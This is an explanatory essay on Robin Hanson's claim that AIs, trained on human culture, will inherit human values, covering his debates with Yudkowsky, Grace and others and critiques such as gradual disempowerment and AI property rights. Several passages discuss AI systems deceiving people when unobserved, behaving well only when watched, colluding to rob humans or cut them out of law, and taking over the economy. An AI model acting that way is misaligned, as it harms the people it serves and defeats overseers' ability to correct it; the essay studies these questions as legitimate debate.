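# Robin Hanson's argument that AIs will inherit human culture and values

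## 1988 to 2022: Mind children, the debate with Yudkowsky, and law before values

Robin Hanson argues that AIs that people build from human culture and put to work in human institutions will be humanity's cultural descendants and will start out with many human values. He concludes that it is fairly easy to get early AIs to behave acceptably, but impossible to keep the values of their distant successors from changing. He sees this as no special reason to fear AI, because human descendants would change too.

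Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and then became an economist at George Mason University. His argument belongs to the debate over alignment, the problem of getting an AI to hold and act on the values that its makers or humanity want it to have. Much of the early worry about alignment rested on "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it gains power over everyone else. Hanson thinks people overrate the chance of foom. He reasons instead from cultural evolution, in which habits, norms and values change as people copy some practices more than others and as some groups outlast others. He told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that a lone human mind is not much better than a chimpanzee's, and that humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate innovations culturally (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019).

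Hanson first made the full case for value inheritance in 2023. This is the claim that AIs will acquire many human values from their training and from the roles they fill. The parts of that case are older, but for some years Hanson gave more weight to a claim about law.

### Moravec's mind children

The image of AIs as offspring comes from roboticist Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that humanity's "artificial progeny" would displace it. He observed that a vast amount of culture is already stored outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, but still depends on living people to maintain it. He argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without biology.

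Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, put this in terms of heredity. Humans have two kinds, one carried by DNA and one passed from mind to mind by example, language, books and, lately, machines. The cultural kind already contains much more information. A fully intelligent robot therefore carries on most of what humans are. Moravec called such robots "the children of our minds" because they learn human skills, share human goals and are shaped by human values. He suggested that an owner might do some of this shaping by saying "good" or "bad" to a robot whose software treats the words as pleasure and pain. The robot would learn new tasks slowly, as a small mammal does.

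Moravec gave much less reason to think that the goals would stay shared. The same essay predicts that robot servants will "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own" and that biological humans will be left on a nature preserve funded by industry in space. Leithauser (1989), who reviewed the book for *The New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA*, thought that Moravec had skimped on the darker moral and psychological side. The review's title comes from a remark by Moravec and reflects his premise that culture is the part of a family that matters. On that view, a family can continue after its biological line ends. Hanson defines a descendant as broadly as Moravec does, to include any later thing that an earlier thing caused and that carries on its tendencies, whether through DNA or culture.

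### What the future inherits

In late 2008 Hanson debated foom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They argued mostly about speed, but near the end Hanson decided that the root of their disagreement was what each man expected the future to inherit.

Hanson's own answer, in the post "Two Visions Of Heritage", was that people inherit a growing stock of innovations from the past: the design of cells, the design of human minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition produced this stock, which includes values as well as beliefs, most of them never written down. The older parts grow slowly, so people rely on newer ones when they can, as farmers did when they gave up hunting. Hanson expected the next such step to be "ems", computer emulations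 of particular human brains. AIs would come later, when someone moved the content of those minds into new mental architectures, and values would keep changing throughout.

He contrasted this with the future he took Yudkowsky to foresee, in which a small team of geniuses designs a seed AI that suddenly grows and takes over the world. That AI would reinvent everything from its architecture and raw data, so it would have little use for earlier culture, and only what the team told it to love would be sure to survive. Hanson instead expected AIs to come from material into which a great many people had already put values. In 2008 he was thinking of content copied from emulated brains. He later relied on a much less direct kind of inheritance, in which networks are trained on what people have written.

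Yudkowsky said that the sketch did not represent his views "even poorly", and then asked a question that Hanson has faced ever since. If values keep changing until almost no one shares yours, what in that future is good by your values, and who brings it about? If the answer is nothing, he wrote, people should take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he would like it. He gave the example of ems who are only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of them live on. He could see why they would feel that way and didn't find it terrible. This mild example doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about changes that Hanson would call a disaster.

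A companion post, "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", addressed Yudkowsky's complaint that economists fill their models with black boxes that resemble humans, only cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky said that opening the boxes and altering the brain designs would take the minds outside the tiny region of possible designs that humans occupy. Hanson found the complaint odd, since critics usually accuse economists of modeling agents too unlike humans. The agents in a simple model are selfish, identical and never mistaken, and an economist could hardly tell whether they were people or AIs. He argued that truly selfish creatures could still run a global economy if they spent somewhat more on policing. Yudkowsky answered that selfish AIs would cooperate too well. They could watch all their investments at once and read the source code of their advisers, so they would easily coordinate to cut humans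 out of the legal system. Both men thus expected AIs to be able to keep agreements with one another, but they disagreed about whether humans would be party to them.

Seven weeks later, Yudkowsky (2009) explained in *Value is Fragile* why he thought so much was at stake. He wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth (metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals). He hoped for a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible projects, but he argued that human value has many parts and that losing a single one can ruin the rest. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discovery, would arrange to have the feeling. A third might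 make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. The Alignment Forum's page on *Complexity of Value* compares the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend.

Yudkowsky argued that a capable mind can learn without human-like boredom. An efficient learner explores only as much as is useful, then keeps choosing the best option it has found. In his view, human boredom, a desire for novelty for its own sake, is a quirk of evolution. He also argued that we can't count on values changing for the better, since the standard of "better" exists only in human brains.

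Hanson commented that he had read all the supporting posts and still disagreed. He asked whether Yudkowsky believed the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values at all. Yudkowsky said the luck was an illusion, because people judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them. Another reader observed that a slightly wrong goal yields a dull universe only if a single agent gains an overwhelming advantage and keeps it; otherwise it has competitors. A third responded to the phone number example that writing down twelve digits from memory is error-prone, but writing each one as you hear it, with someone to correct you, is not. Both readers' objections tie the fragility of values to foom. A missing value is fatal if one AI gets one chance to determine the future, but if many AIs arrive over decades and people can correct them, much of the danger depends on whether the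 corrections work.

### Law before values

Hanson went on to argue that people who worried about robots' values were worrying about the wrong thing, not that AIs would keep human values. He thought two groups had made this mistake in 2009. When he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, short-lived ones that were easy to kill and had no values of their own. Experts he met at a workshop that autumn were happy with powerful robots but insisted that they have the right values.

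Suppose, he wrote, that you had to leave your country and pick another. You would want a place where your skills earned something, goods were cheap and nobody robbed you. You would not look for short and sickly citizens, or study how they answered surveys about values. Similarly, you would want robots of roughly human ability, like immigrants to your own country, to be capable and law-abiding so that they made good trading partners. Their tastes would matter a little if they crowded your favourite hiking trail or outvoted you, but if they got what they wanted mainly by trade, you would not need to care much what they wanted. Once robots far outstrip humans, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. You would have few skills to sell, so you would depend on the locals respecting your property. In an economy that rich, even a modest holding would buy you a comfortable place to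 live and watch events unfold.

The philosopher David Chalmers held the opposite view. In a paper on superintelligence, he warned that an AI could cause disaster without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, no humans would be left in the long run. Hanson (2010) answered in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons to fear foreigners, and he discussed three of those reasons.

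People evolved a fear of strangers because their ancestors could keep the peace only with those they knew. Trade, contracts and treaties have since removed most of the basis for that fear, and they require only that people can predict the other side and translate its language. People may also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them for scarce things such as houses with sea views. Different values reduce this competition, since a robot that prefers mountains won't bid for a sea view. Hanson admitted that horses did very badly when cars replaced them, because most could no longer earn their keep, but he thought that modest savings and secure property would spare human descendants the same fate. War and theft remain real dangers, and he argued that the remedies are binding commitments and the monitoring of key acts, which depend little on sympathy or similarity.

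Readers thought he was saying that robots' values make no difference, so he added a note to deny it. He objected that the obsession with values crowds out better precautions, and he named two. Humans and robots could live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and they could use the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves and with each other. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later criticized Chalmers's ideal of proving that AIs, and every system they go on to build, will always have benign values. He wrote that even attempting this would take very strict controls over all later generations. He preferred strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, through which the old could save for themselves and pay the young to preserve particular loyalties. Descendants would hesitate to break such contracts for fear of undermining the contract law their own society relied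 on.

In the posts on law, Hanson argued that people can live safely beside minds whose values differ from theirs, provided that both sides keep a common law. The value inheritance claim is that the values will not differ so much to begin with. Either claim could be true without the other. AIs might start with human values and, like many humans, rob the weak when they can, or they might have alien values and scrupulously honour contracts. The case for law therefore needs its own support, and in these posts Hanson mostly assumed that the powerful would find law worth keeping.

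### When do the powerful steal?

Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, at first doubted that law could restrain AIs much stronger than humans. She started from the premise that the powerful gain by taking someone's property when its value to them, minus the cost of taking it, exceeds the value of whatever the owner would produce with it.

To use invented numbers, suppose a human owns land worth 10 to an AI, seizing it would cost the AI 3, and the human, left alone, would produce goods worth 8. Theft yields only 7, so the AI does better to trade. If AIs then improve until they can make the same land worth 20, and nothing else changes, theft yields 17 against the same 8, and the human loses the land.

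Grace partly changed her mind because this calculation includes only one AI and one human. Law operates in a large group whose members have committed in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so an AI that robs a human also faces the other AIs. If it can expect punishment worth 12, the cost of taking the land rises from 3 to 15, theft yields only 5, and trade is again the better choice. The AI could escape punishment by persuading most of the others to join in, but recruiting them is risky because any of them might report the plot. Success would also set a precedent. Suppose the AI has other property worth 100, and robbing the humans creates a one-in-ten chance that a later majority will take it. The expected loss of 10 reduces the gain from theft to 7, even if nobody punishes the AI. Neither deterrent requires the AIs to have human feelings.

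Human feelings may also help keep the peace today, since most people would not rob a helpless minority even if they could do it safely. Grace could not tell how much of the peace comes from these feelings and how much from law. She looked at groups the majority has little sympathy for, such as criminals and hated minorities. They fare worse than others, but she thought they usually fare much better than they would without law.

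She also saw where the protection would fail. An agent stronger than everyone else combined can ignore the law, and three agents that together match the rest could conspire far more easily than millions could. An obvious line between humans and AIs is also dangerous, because each AI could guess without a plot that the others would take its side, and robbing humans would look like a special case that threatened no one else. She therefore favoured a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures under a single legal system, which is close to Hanson's advice about living intermingled.

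Grace partly agreed with Hanson about values. She wrote that an AI that truly wanted you to flourish would be far better than one that merely traded with you, but that few people could check whether they had one. Outsiders can, with some effort, find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but not whether all its decisions serve human values. She therefore thought rules were the better tool for everyone except the programmer, unless the first AI is so powerful that nobody else has a say. In that case she agreed that its values would matter most, so the argument again depends on whether foom happens.

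### Hanson's position in 2019

By his September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson was saying outright, though briefly, that AIs would inherit human values. He said of the first AIs that "we will make them corresponding to our values in many ways", even without trying, because they will have to fit into our world and act as our agents. Agents sometimes serve themselves instead of the people they work for, but Hanson denied that cleverness makes this worse and said that the economic literature on this problem does not support the idea.

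Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that most work on AI risk should wait until there were concrete systems with concrete faults. AI has since progressed faster than he forecast. His advice to wait depended heavily on that forecast, but his claims about values did not.

Hanson granted that AIs could drift from where they started, as nobody has a firm way to stop them. But he saw no firm way to stop human culture from drifting either. Human values have already changed enormously, and better propaganda and direct tinkering with minds could change them much more. Without some bound on the process, he said, one has to model it as a random walk, a series of undirected steps that can end up arbitrarily far from its start. He did not share some people's trust that a common human nature would keep their descendants within limits. He told his interviewers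 that anyone who prizes today's values and fears drift should worry about human descendants too.

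## 2023: Why AIs would start with our values, and what that means for alignment

Hanson gave inherited values only a few sentences when he spoke to AI Impacts in 2019, but he developed them into a full argument in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had collected ten thousand signatures for a six-month moratorium on AI research. Yudkowsky went further in *Time*, calling for an indefinite worldwide shutdown because he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone built it under conditions like those at the time. Hanson's blog post *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, from that spring, opens with a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults. About 69% supported a six-month pause, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

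Hanson thought most of this was fear of the future in general. In four decades among futurists and their audiences, he had seen people grow deeply uncomfortable with almost any distant future once someone described it in plausible detail. Usually they could tell themselves it was science fiction. ChatGPT made that harder, and he worried the public would vote to stop AI, much as he believed it had voted to stop nuclear energy fifty years before.

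He answered in two essays for the online magazine Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in April and *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* in August. He also wrote blog posts and recorded many conversations with people who held a wide range of views on AI risk.

### The premises

The case has five premises.

1. AIs learn from human culture. On the podcast Bankless, co-host David Hoffman objected that a child continues a long line of parents and children, while a new AI has no such history to supply it with values. Hanson replied that nobody is drawing AIs at random from the space of all possible algorithms. Large language models, the most impressive recent ones, model themselves on us. He was confident that our AIs would resemble us more than any alien civilisation's AIs would. That is a low bar, since an AI could clear it and still lack something people think essential.

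2. Companies build AIs to fit roles shaped for humans. They want profits, and for the next few decades they will seek them by putting AIs into the social slots that people used to fill. An AI lawyer will have to talk to clients somewhat as a human lawyer does. Hanson grants that AIs will think only roughly as humans do, but he says the same of humans and their organisations. He expects many other AIs to be narrow tools, such as route planners, with no general goals to worry about.

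3. Makers and customers choose, test and pay for acceptable behaviour. An AI's values show in its ordinary work, and its makers can also try it in unusual situations. When it misbehaves, they and their customers bear most of the cost, so they have good reason to keep watch. Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrased several of the recorded conversations, and in his version of the one with Katja Grace, Hanson compares this process to bringing up children. Adults press the young to act as if they held society's values, and eventually the young acquire them.

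4. AIs that build new AIs pass these traits on. Hanson writes in the August Quillette essay that people are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value such things as laughter, friendship, markets, law and liberty, and that AIs will tend to give their successors the same. In Lantz's paraphrase of the talk with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, Hanson adds that early choices can persist for a very long time when competition does not force a single answer. His examples are the locations of cities and the choice of computer languages.

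5. Law and competition, more than goodwill, keep the peace. Hanson had argued this since 2009, and on Bankless he added the example of retirees. Working adults could kill them all and take their savings, but each of the killers would then have to wonder who was next.

Hanson's argument depends heavily on the comparison with children, because customers pay for behaviour and cannot inspect the values behind it, so an AI might behave well only when someone is watching. In the April Quillette essay, Hanson accepts that AIs might act strangely in unfamiliar situations and deceive people when they can get away with it. He replies that humans do so too, which is why we test people in unusual situations and monitor them more closely when their circumstances change quickly. This answers the objection only if tests can catch a deceptive AI about as well as they catch a deceptive employee, which would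 have to be determined by experiment.

The fourth premise has the weakest support. Cities do stay where their founders put them, but this shows only that some legacies last, not that the lasting ones will be those people care about most. The argument includes the premise about law partly for this reason, since law is supposed to protect people even where inheritance is incomplete.

### Descendants in the literal sense

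Hanson says that AIs are "literally our descendants", and he means this as a claim about evolution. In the August Quillette essay he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he argues that for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture. By this definition, an AI that takes up our music, laws and habits of inquiry carries our genes even though it has no DNA.

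Some readers called this a crazy metaphor. Hanson replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he was using the word in a broad, technical sense from the general theory of Darwinian selection, which includes DNA evolution as a special case.

His definition of descendants covers some odd cases. If you kick pebbles and they knock other pebbles the same way, those other pebbles are technically your descendants, but they share very little with you and friction soon ends the line. A self-copying computer virus is also a descendant of its author, and its line might last longer if the author let it alter its copies. A novel resembles its writer, and if it inspires other authors to write similar novels, those authors and their books also count, although novels depend on people to reproduce them.

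Even a pebble can count as a descendant, so the term alone is no guide to what people should care about. Hanson therefore ranks descendants as more worth indulging if they inherit more of your features, need your support more, do less harm to your other descendants, and seem likelier to spread under a broad range of conditions. He thinks advanced AIs will rank very high because they are "inheriting pretty much everything about our culture" that they can. But AIs that killed off humans would do badly on the harm criterion, however much of our culture they carried, so the high ranking depends on the premises about testing and law.

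The definition is meant to separate descendants from rivals. According to Hanson, evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who compare AI to an alien invasion wrongly class it as a rival rather than a descendant.

Hanson sees AI as an expansion into the space of possible minds, similar to people settling outer space. He imagines someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth. Earth people dominate now, but space is much bigger, so this person fears that space people would one day dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson replies that there are no space people yet. Everyone's genes are on Earth, and the first settlers would carry them outward, so a ban wouldn't protect one lineage from another.

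He allows two exceptions. People who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's have some reason to object, and taking sides may make sense once both populations exist. Both exceptions also apply to AI. A small culture that has left little writing for AIs to learn from could reasonably expect to do worse than others, and the argument against taking sides is strongest before capable AIs exist.

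### Partiality

If fear of AI is a mistake, Hanson needs to explain why so many thoughtful people make it. He began looking for an explanation because of a puzzling disagreement between forecasters. Ezra Karger, of the Chicago Federal Reserve, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The median expert gave a 3.9% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that left fewer than 5,000 humans alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Hanson had heard a rumour that the study covered four large risks and that AI was the only one on which long discussion did not narrow the gap between the two groups.

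After his conversations about AI risk, Hanson proposed in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that how strongly people favour humans over AIs explains most of the disagreement. People who strongly favour their own race or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives, and to believe that each side has a fixed essence. Hanson found the same pattern in attitudes to AI. Those who most favour humans expect early AIs to differ more from us, to change faster, and to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at plotting together. They also expect human descendants to change slowly, for good reasons, and within limits set by some human core.

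These beliefs are logically separate, so Hanson takes their occurring together as evidence that a common feeling drives them. He grants that causation can also run the other way, from seeing differences to taking sides. Something other than partiality could also link the beliefs. One reader of the post suggested that the worried side pictures AI as a mindless optimiser with no values at all, and that most of their other views follow from that picture. If so, the two sides disagree about what AIs will be, and calling one side partial does not settle who is right.

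Hanson's evolutionary criticism rests on what he calls fertile factions, which are groups such as your family or region. Favouring such a group usually promotes your genes or culture, because the group contains more of them than its rivals do, so selection could produce loyalty to it. Favouring your generation over later ones, or Earth over space that is still empty, has no such effect. Hanson thinks our minds have over-generalised from loyalty to fertile factions to a rule that we should oppose others in proportion to how different they feel, which would lead us to oppose AIs strongly because they feel about as different as anything can.

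From this he concludes that people should distrust the intuition, particularly as philosophers already suspect intuitions that favour one's own group. This step is weaker than the explanation before it, because fondness for descendants is also an evolved instinct, and someone who has learned to distrust the first instinct may not see why the second deserves more respect. Hanson admits to a bias of his own, saying that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of deviant styles of thought than most people are.

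### A lower standard and a different comparison

Hanson's argument makes alignment look easier partly by setting a lower standard for it. As Hanson reads them, the people he calls doomers want AIs that are certain never to depart from their makers' wishes. He calls this eternal enslavement or mind control and points out that nobody demands it of people or firms. We don't fully trust employees, companies and governments, so we make them compete, check up on them and punish them when they break the law, and this has worked well enough. He would hold early AIs to the same standard. In the April Quillette essay, he writes that their worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually don't harm the rest of the world. Where AIs might harm outsiders more than their makers, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

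By this standard, alignment is mostly ordinary management, which people have long experience with. The standard is reasonable as long as AI failures stay about as large as those of a dishonest manager or a rogue firm. Hanson expects that they will, because each AI will have many competitors of similar ability.

Hanson also changed what he compares AI with. In his May 2023 *Overcoming Bias* post "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI", he asks readers to imagine a future in which people somehow prevent AIs from ever taking control. He thinks they would not like that future much either. Anthropologists have found that humans are so plastic that people raised in different cultures think and act very differently. Over the last 100,000 years, cultural change has roughly tracked the pace of technical and economic change, and Hanson expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century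 or so. He told Bankless that we have already rejected our ancestors' religions, their patriotism and their loyalty to family and clan. Our own descendants will probably treat our values the same way, and they could also deceive us, revolt and take our property.

The speed makes this a problem for people now alive. In April 2023 Hanson considered a world where culture changes a hundred times faster, so that a decade brings as much change as a thousand years would at current rates. Someone who lived in that world for 50 years would see as much change as 5,000 years would bring at today's pace, or 2,500 years at the fiftyfold rate. The older generation could hope to retire and live on its investments, but Hanson wrote that this was far from assured if change came that fast.

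So he asks how much AI adds to a danger that exists anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 12% chance that AI descendants will violently dispossess the people then living, and a 10% chance that human descendants would do so in a world without AI. AI then adds 2 percentage points, and for Hanson only those 2 points are a reason to fear AI in particular. Someone else might accept the 12% for AI but disagree with Hanson about humans, giving human descendants only a 1% chance of such a revolt. For that person, AI adds 11 points.

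The subtraction also assumes both outcomes are equally bad. If a revolt by human descendants seems half as bad, perhaps because humanity survives it, the 10% offsets only 5 points and AI adds 7 points. When Hanson asked his readers to compare the two, most said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans, since humans must still share more of what we value. He complained that they could hardly explain why.

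Another difficulty with the baseline is that a fiftyfold acceleration is a lot to expect from the things Hanson says could transform human values without AI: genetic engineering, mind-reading, social media and emulated brains. In Lantz's paraphrase, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that he could hardly picture a civilisation whose technology kept advancing but never led to increasingly intelligent computers. If AI is the main cause of the acceleration, values would change more slowly without it, and more of the danger comes from AI.

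### Easy at first, impossible later

According to Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz suggested that Hanson thinks alignment is easy in the short run and impossible in the long run, and Hanson agreed. The easy task is getting near-future AIs to behave roughly well enough, while the impossible one is guaranteeing that their successors will never evolve into something radically different.

Hanson does not much mind failing at the second task. He compares it to leaving property to grandchildren who then ignore your instructions. Mowshowitz asks how badly AIs would have to behave before Hanson wished nobody had built them. Lantz reports that Hanson's test is whether he would rather humanity had lived some further number of years and then died out. Hanson finds such judgments very hard, though he says a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him.

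*AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suggests roughly when the short run ends. Hanson expects AIs' values to drift along with ours while AIs remain a minority of the economy. Once they dominate it, he expects the drift to continue with less human influence. In August 2023 he thought AIs were still at least decades from being able to replace people at most job tasks, so the short run, when alignment is easy, would last a long time.

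But if culture changes fast enough, the long run could come soon. Hanson made this point on Bankless when he asked his hosts how they would feel if changes they expected in a million years arrived in a hundred. If a decade brought a thousand years of change, as he imagines, people who had safely managed the first AIs could live to see successors they could not control.

### How likely Hanson thinks catastrophe is

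In April 2023, after going through the assumptions of the foom scenario for Bankless, Hanson put its probability at "much less than one percent". The scenario assumes that an AI finds a way to improve itself that is far better than all other methods, works on a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude. It also assumes that the AI's owners fail to notice, that the AI becomes an agent with its own plans, that its goals change radically, and that no internal conflicts slow it down.

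Hanson debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in July 2024. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira gave Hanson's probability of doom as under 1% and his own as about 50%. Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* explains the low figure as the product of the probabilities of seven assumptions. If each has a 50% chance and all are independent, the chance that all seven hold is about 0.8%.

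Shapira objected that the assumptions are not independent. If an AI has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with ours, then monitoring has probably failed. As an invented example, suppose that three of the seven assumptions each have a 50% chance of holding and that, if all three hold, each of the other four has a 90% chance. The chance that all seven hold is then about 8%, roughly ten times higher than if each had an independent 50% chance.

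Many people who work on AI give higher odds of catastrophe than Hanson does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the chance at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Part of the gap may come from what each side counts as a catastrophe. Hanson expects AIs to eventually dominate the economy and their values to drift away from ours. If that happens lawfully, he regards it as succession, while many of the people he argues with would call it a catastrophe.

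## 2023 to 2026: Objections about law, later change and loyalty to descendants

Hanson can treat an economy run by AIs as a lawful succession only if the law still protects people once nobody needs their work. Even critics who accept much of his view doubt that the law would do so.

### Law after people stop being useful

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to Hanson's charge that people fear AI out of partiality. He argues that whether the charge is fair depends on whether AIs are more likely than future humans to murder, seize property and overthrow governments, or to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, Carlsmith argues, you are right to worry about Bob getting power, and it isn't prejudiced to do so.

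Carlsmith argues that Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that people will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will share our values in the ways that matter. A worker can do a job well for years while caring only about the pay. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes, without enough argument, that legal and social incentives will keep protecting humans after AIs have most of the hard power.

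Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how those incentives could fail without any revolt. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because these systems need human labour and thought, so they eventually collapse if they neglect people's basic needs. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people.

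AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that let AIs decide. As wages shrink, people also lose power as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say, and companies enriched by AI can spend money to shape laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay wealthy but no longer direct the economy. In the worse one, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials without stealing anything from them. As a hypothetical example, if someone's income triples while the price of land rises tenfold, they can afford only 30% as much land as before.

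This could happen without AIs conspiring, even if every AI did what its designers intended. It is harder for Hanson to answer than a robot coup, because the law forbids theft but allows AIs to outbid people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People might use their remaining influence to slow AI down, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't.

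Hanson had long expected people to lose their wages. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he wrote that almost all the money paid for tasks would eventually go to robots or their owners, perhaps after centuries. In his April 2023 Quillette essay, he expected AIs and their owners to grow richer relative to everyone else, which includes almost everyone alive. He supports insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. It could keep people solvent, but they would have to collect on it when they had little bargaining power.

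Scott Aaronson, who is not a doomer, raised a related doubt in 2023. *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* describes their conversation as an attempt to set out possibilities other than Yudkowsky's. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson said that law and competition keep corporations in line, since a firm can usually find employees willing to do whatever pays. Aaronson answered that corporations are made up of people, whom others can blame. Hanson thought this made no difference, because an AI in the same job would also have to behave if the law could hold it accountable. He said there were many known ways to arrange that, but society hadn't chosen one. Aaronson also observed that law and culture change together. A Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have wanted to know about the culture as well as the current laws. The example is hard for Hanson because the danger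 came from governments that rewrote the law.

### Who would be next?

Hanson's main answer is that the powerful have their own reasons to keep the law. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he makes this conditional on robots gaining power gradually and respecting the law at each step. He and Grace had already argued that an AI that helped to rob humans would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next.

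Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, turns this into a policy proposal. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. His first example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. He argues that they don't because everyone else would then fear for their own property, and people who expect confiscation stop working and investing. In the February 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he added the example of Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60%.

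Assadi would therefore let AIs with stable goals own property, make contracts and refuse work, so that they come to depend on the system that protects humans. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that without such rights, humans and AIs will be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disable the other, whatever the other does. Rights to contract, own property and sue would make a long series of small trades more attractive than conflict. Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will still want to hire humans, for instance to maintain data centres, whereas Assadi allows for humans living entirely on rents and dividends.

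The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, thought the Alaskan comparison failed here because Alaskans produce things, could put up some fight and are in much the same position as other Americans. He argued that if humans produce nothing, robbing them discourages no useful work, and AIs could agree to rob only the useless. Assadi answered by imagining three grades of AI. The weakest still have jobs, and will have savings by the time better models make them as obsolete as humans. They would not want a rule that anyone who stops being useful forfeits their property.

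This assumes that AI continues to improve and that old AIs can't keep up. Assadi asked why, if AIs could upgrade themselves indefinitely, humans couldn't do the same. Filan replied that an AI looks much easier to upgrade, since engineers can log its training data and examine all its neurons. Assadi fell back on emulated humans, who would share those advantages, but that protects only people willing and able to become emulations.

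The fear of being next deters AIs only if they don't see themselves as one side. Hanson makes a good point that they may not, which many takeover stories overlook. A reader of Carlsmith's essay compared AIs to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight but have never tried, because they want different things and hardly think of themselves as a group. AIs that work for rival firms and hold different property may have as little reason to unite. This makes a joint seizure of human property less likely, but it does much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because AIs compete fiercely with one another.

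### What competition would keep

Even if the law holds, competition could remove whatever kindness AIs inherit. Hanson repeatedly discussed how far values can change in his 2023 conversations. Grace thought there were limits for humans but not for AIs, which could value anything. In Lantz's paraphrase, she said that people's instrumental values, the things they want as means, change a great deal, while core values such as experiencing happiness change little. Hanson answered that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that people can't tell which of their goals are fundamental, such as whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. Grace was still sure that a world where a number in a ledger grew and nobody experienced anything would lack what she cares about.

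Hanson thought the market could solve this cheaply. If customers care whether AIs have experiences, they will pay for AIs that seem to have them, and the easiest way to make AIs seem to have experiences may be to give them some. He guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for an assistant or cook with an inner life. Grace suspected that they might prefer one without. If she is right, the customers Hanson relies on to pass on human traits would pay for AIs that lack inner life, one of the most important of those traits.

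Zvi Mowshowitz cared more about the direction of change. He thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of the modern world and approve of much of it, including the end of slavery. Hanson listed things they would hate, such as our promiscuity and habit of talking back to authority. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine even with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He trusted the way biological humans adapt, but he thought AI would drive change very differently.

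Aaronson thought the speed of change was crucial. In his view, people can accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually leads somewhere very strange, but an abrupt takeover gives them little chance to influence what replaces them. Hanson expects AI to change continuously, with each version close to the last. He also told Mowshowitz that the economy, which now doubles roughly every 15 years, could double every year and "we" would still be adapting. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said whoever the dominant actors in the economy are, so by his definition "we" could adapt even if humans fell hopelessly behind.

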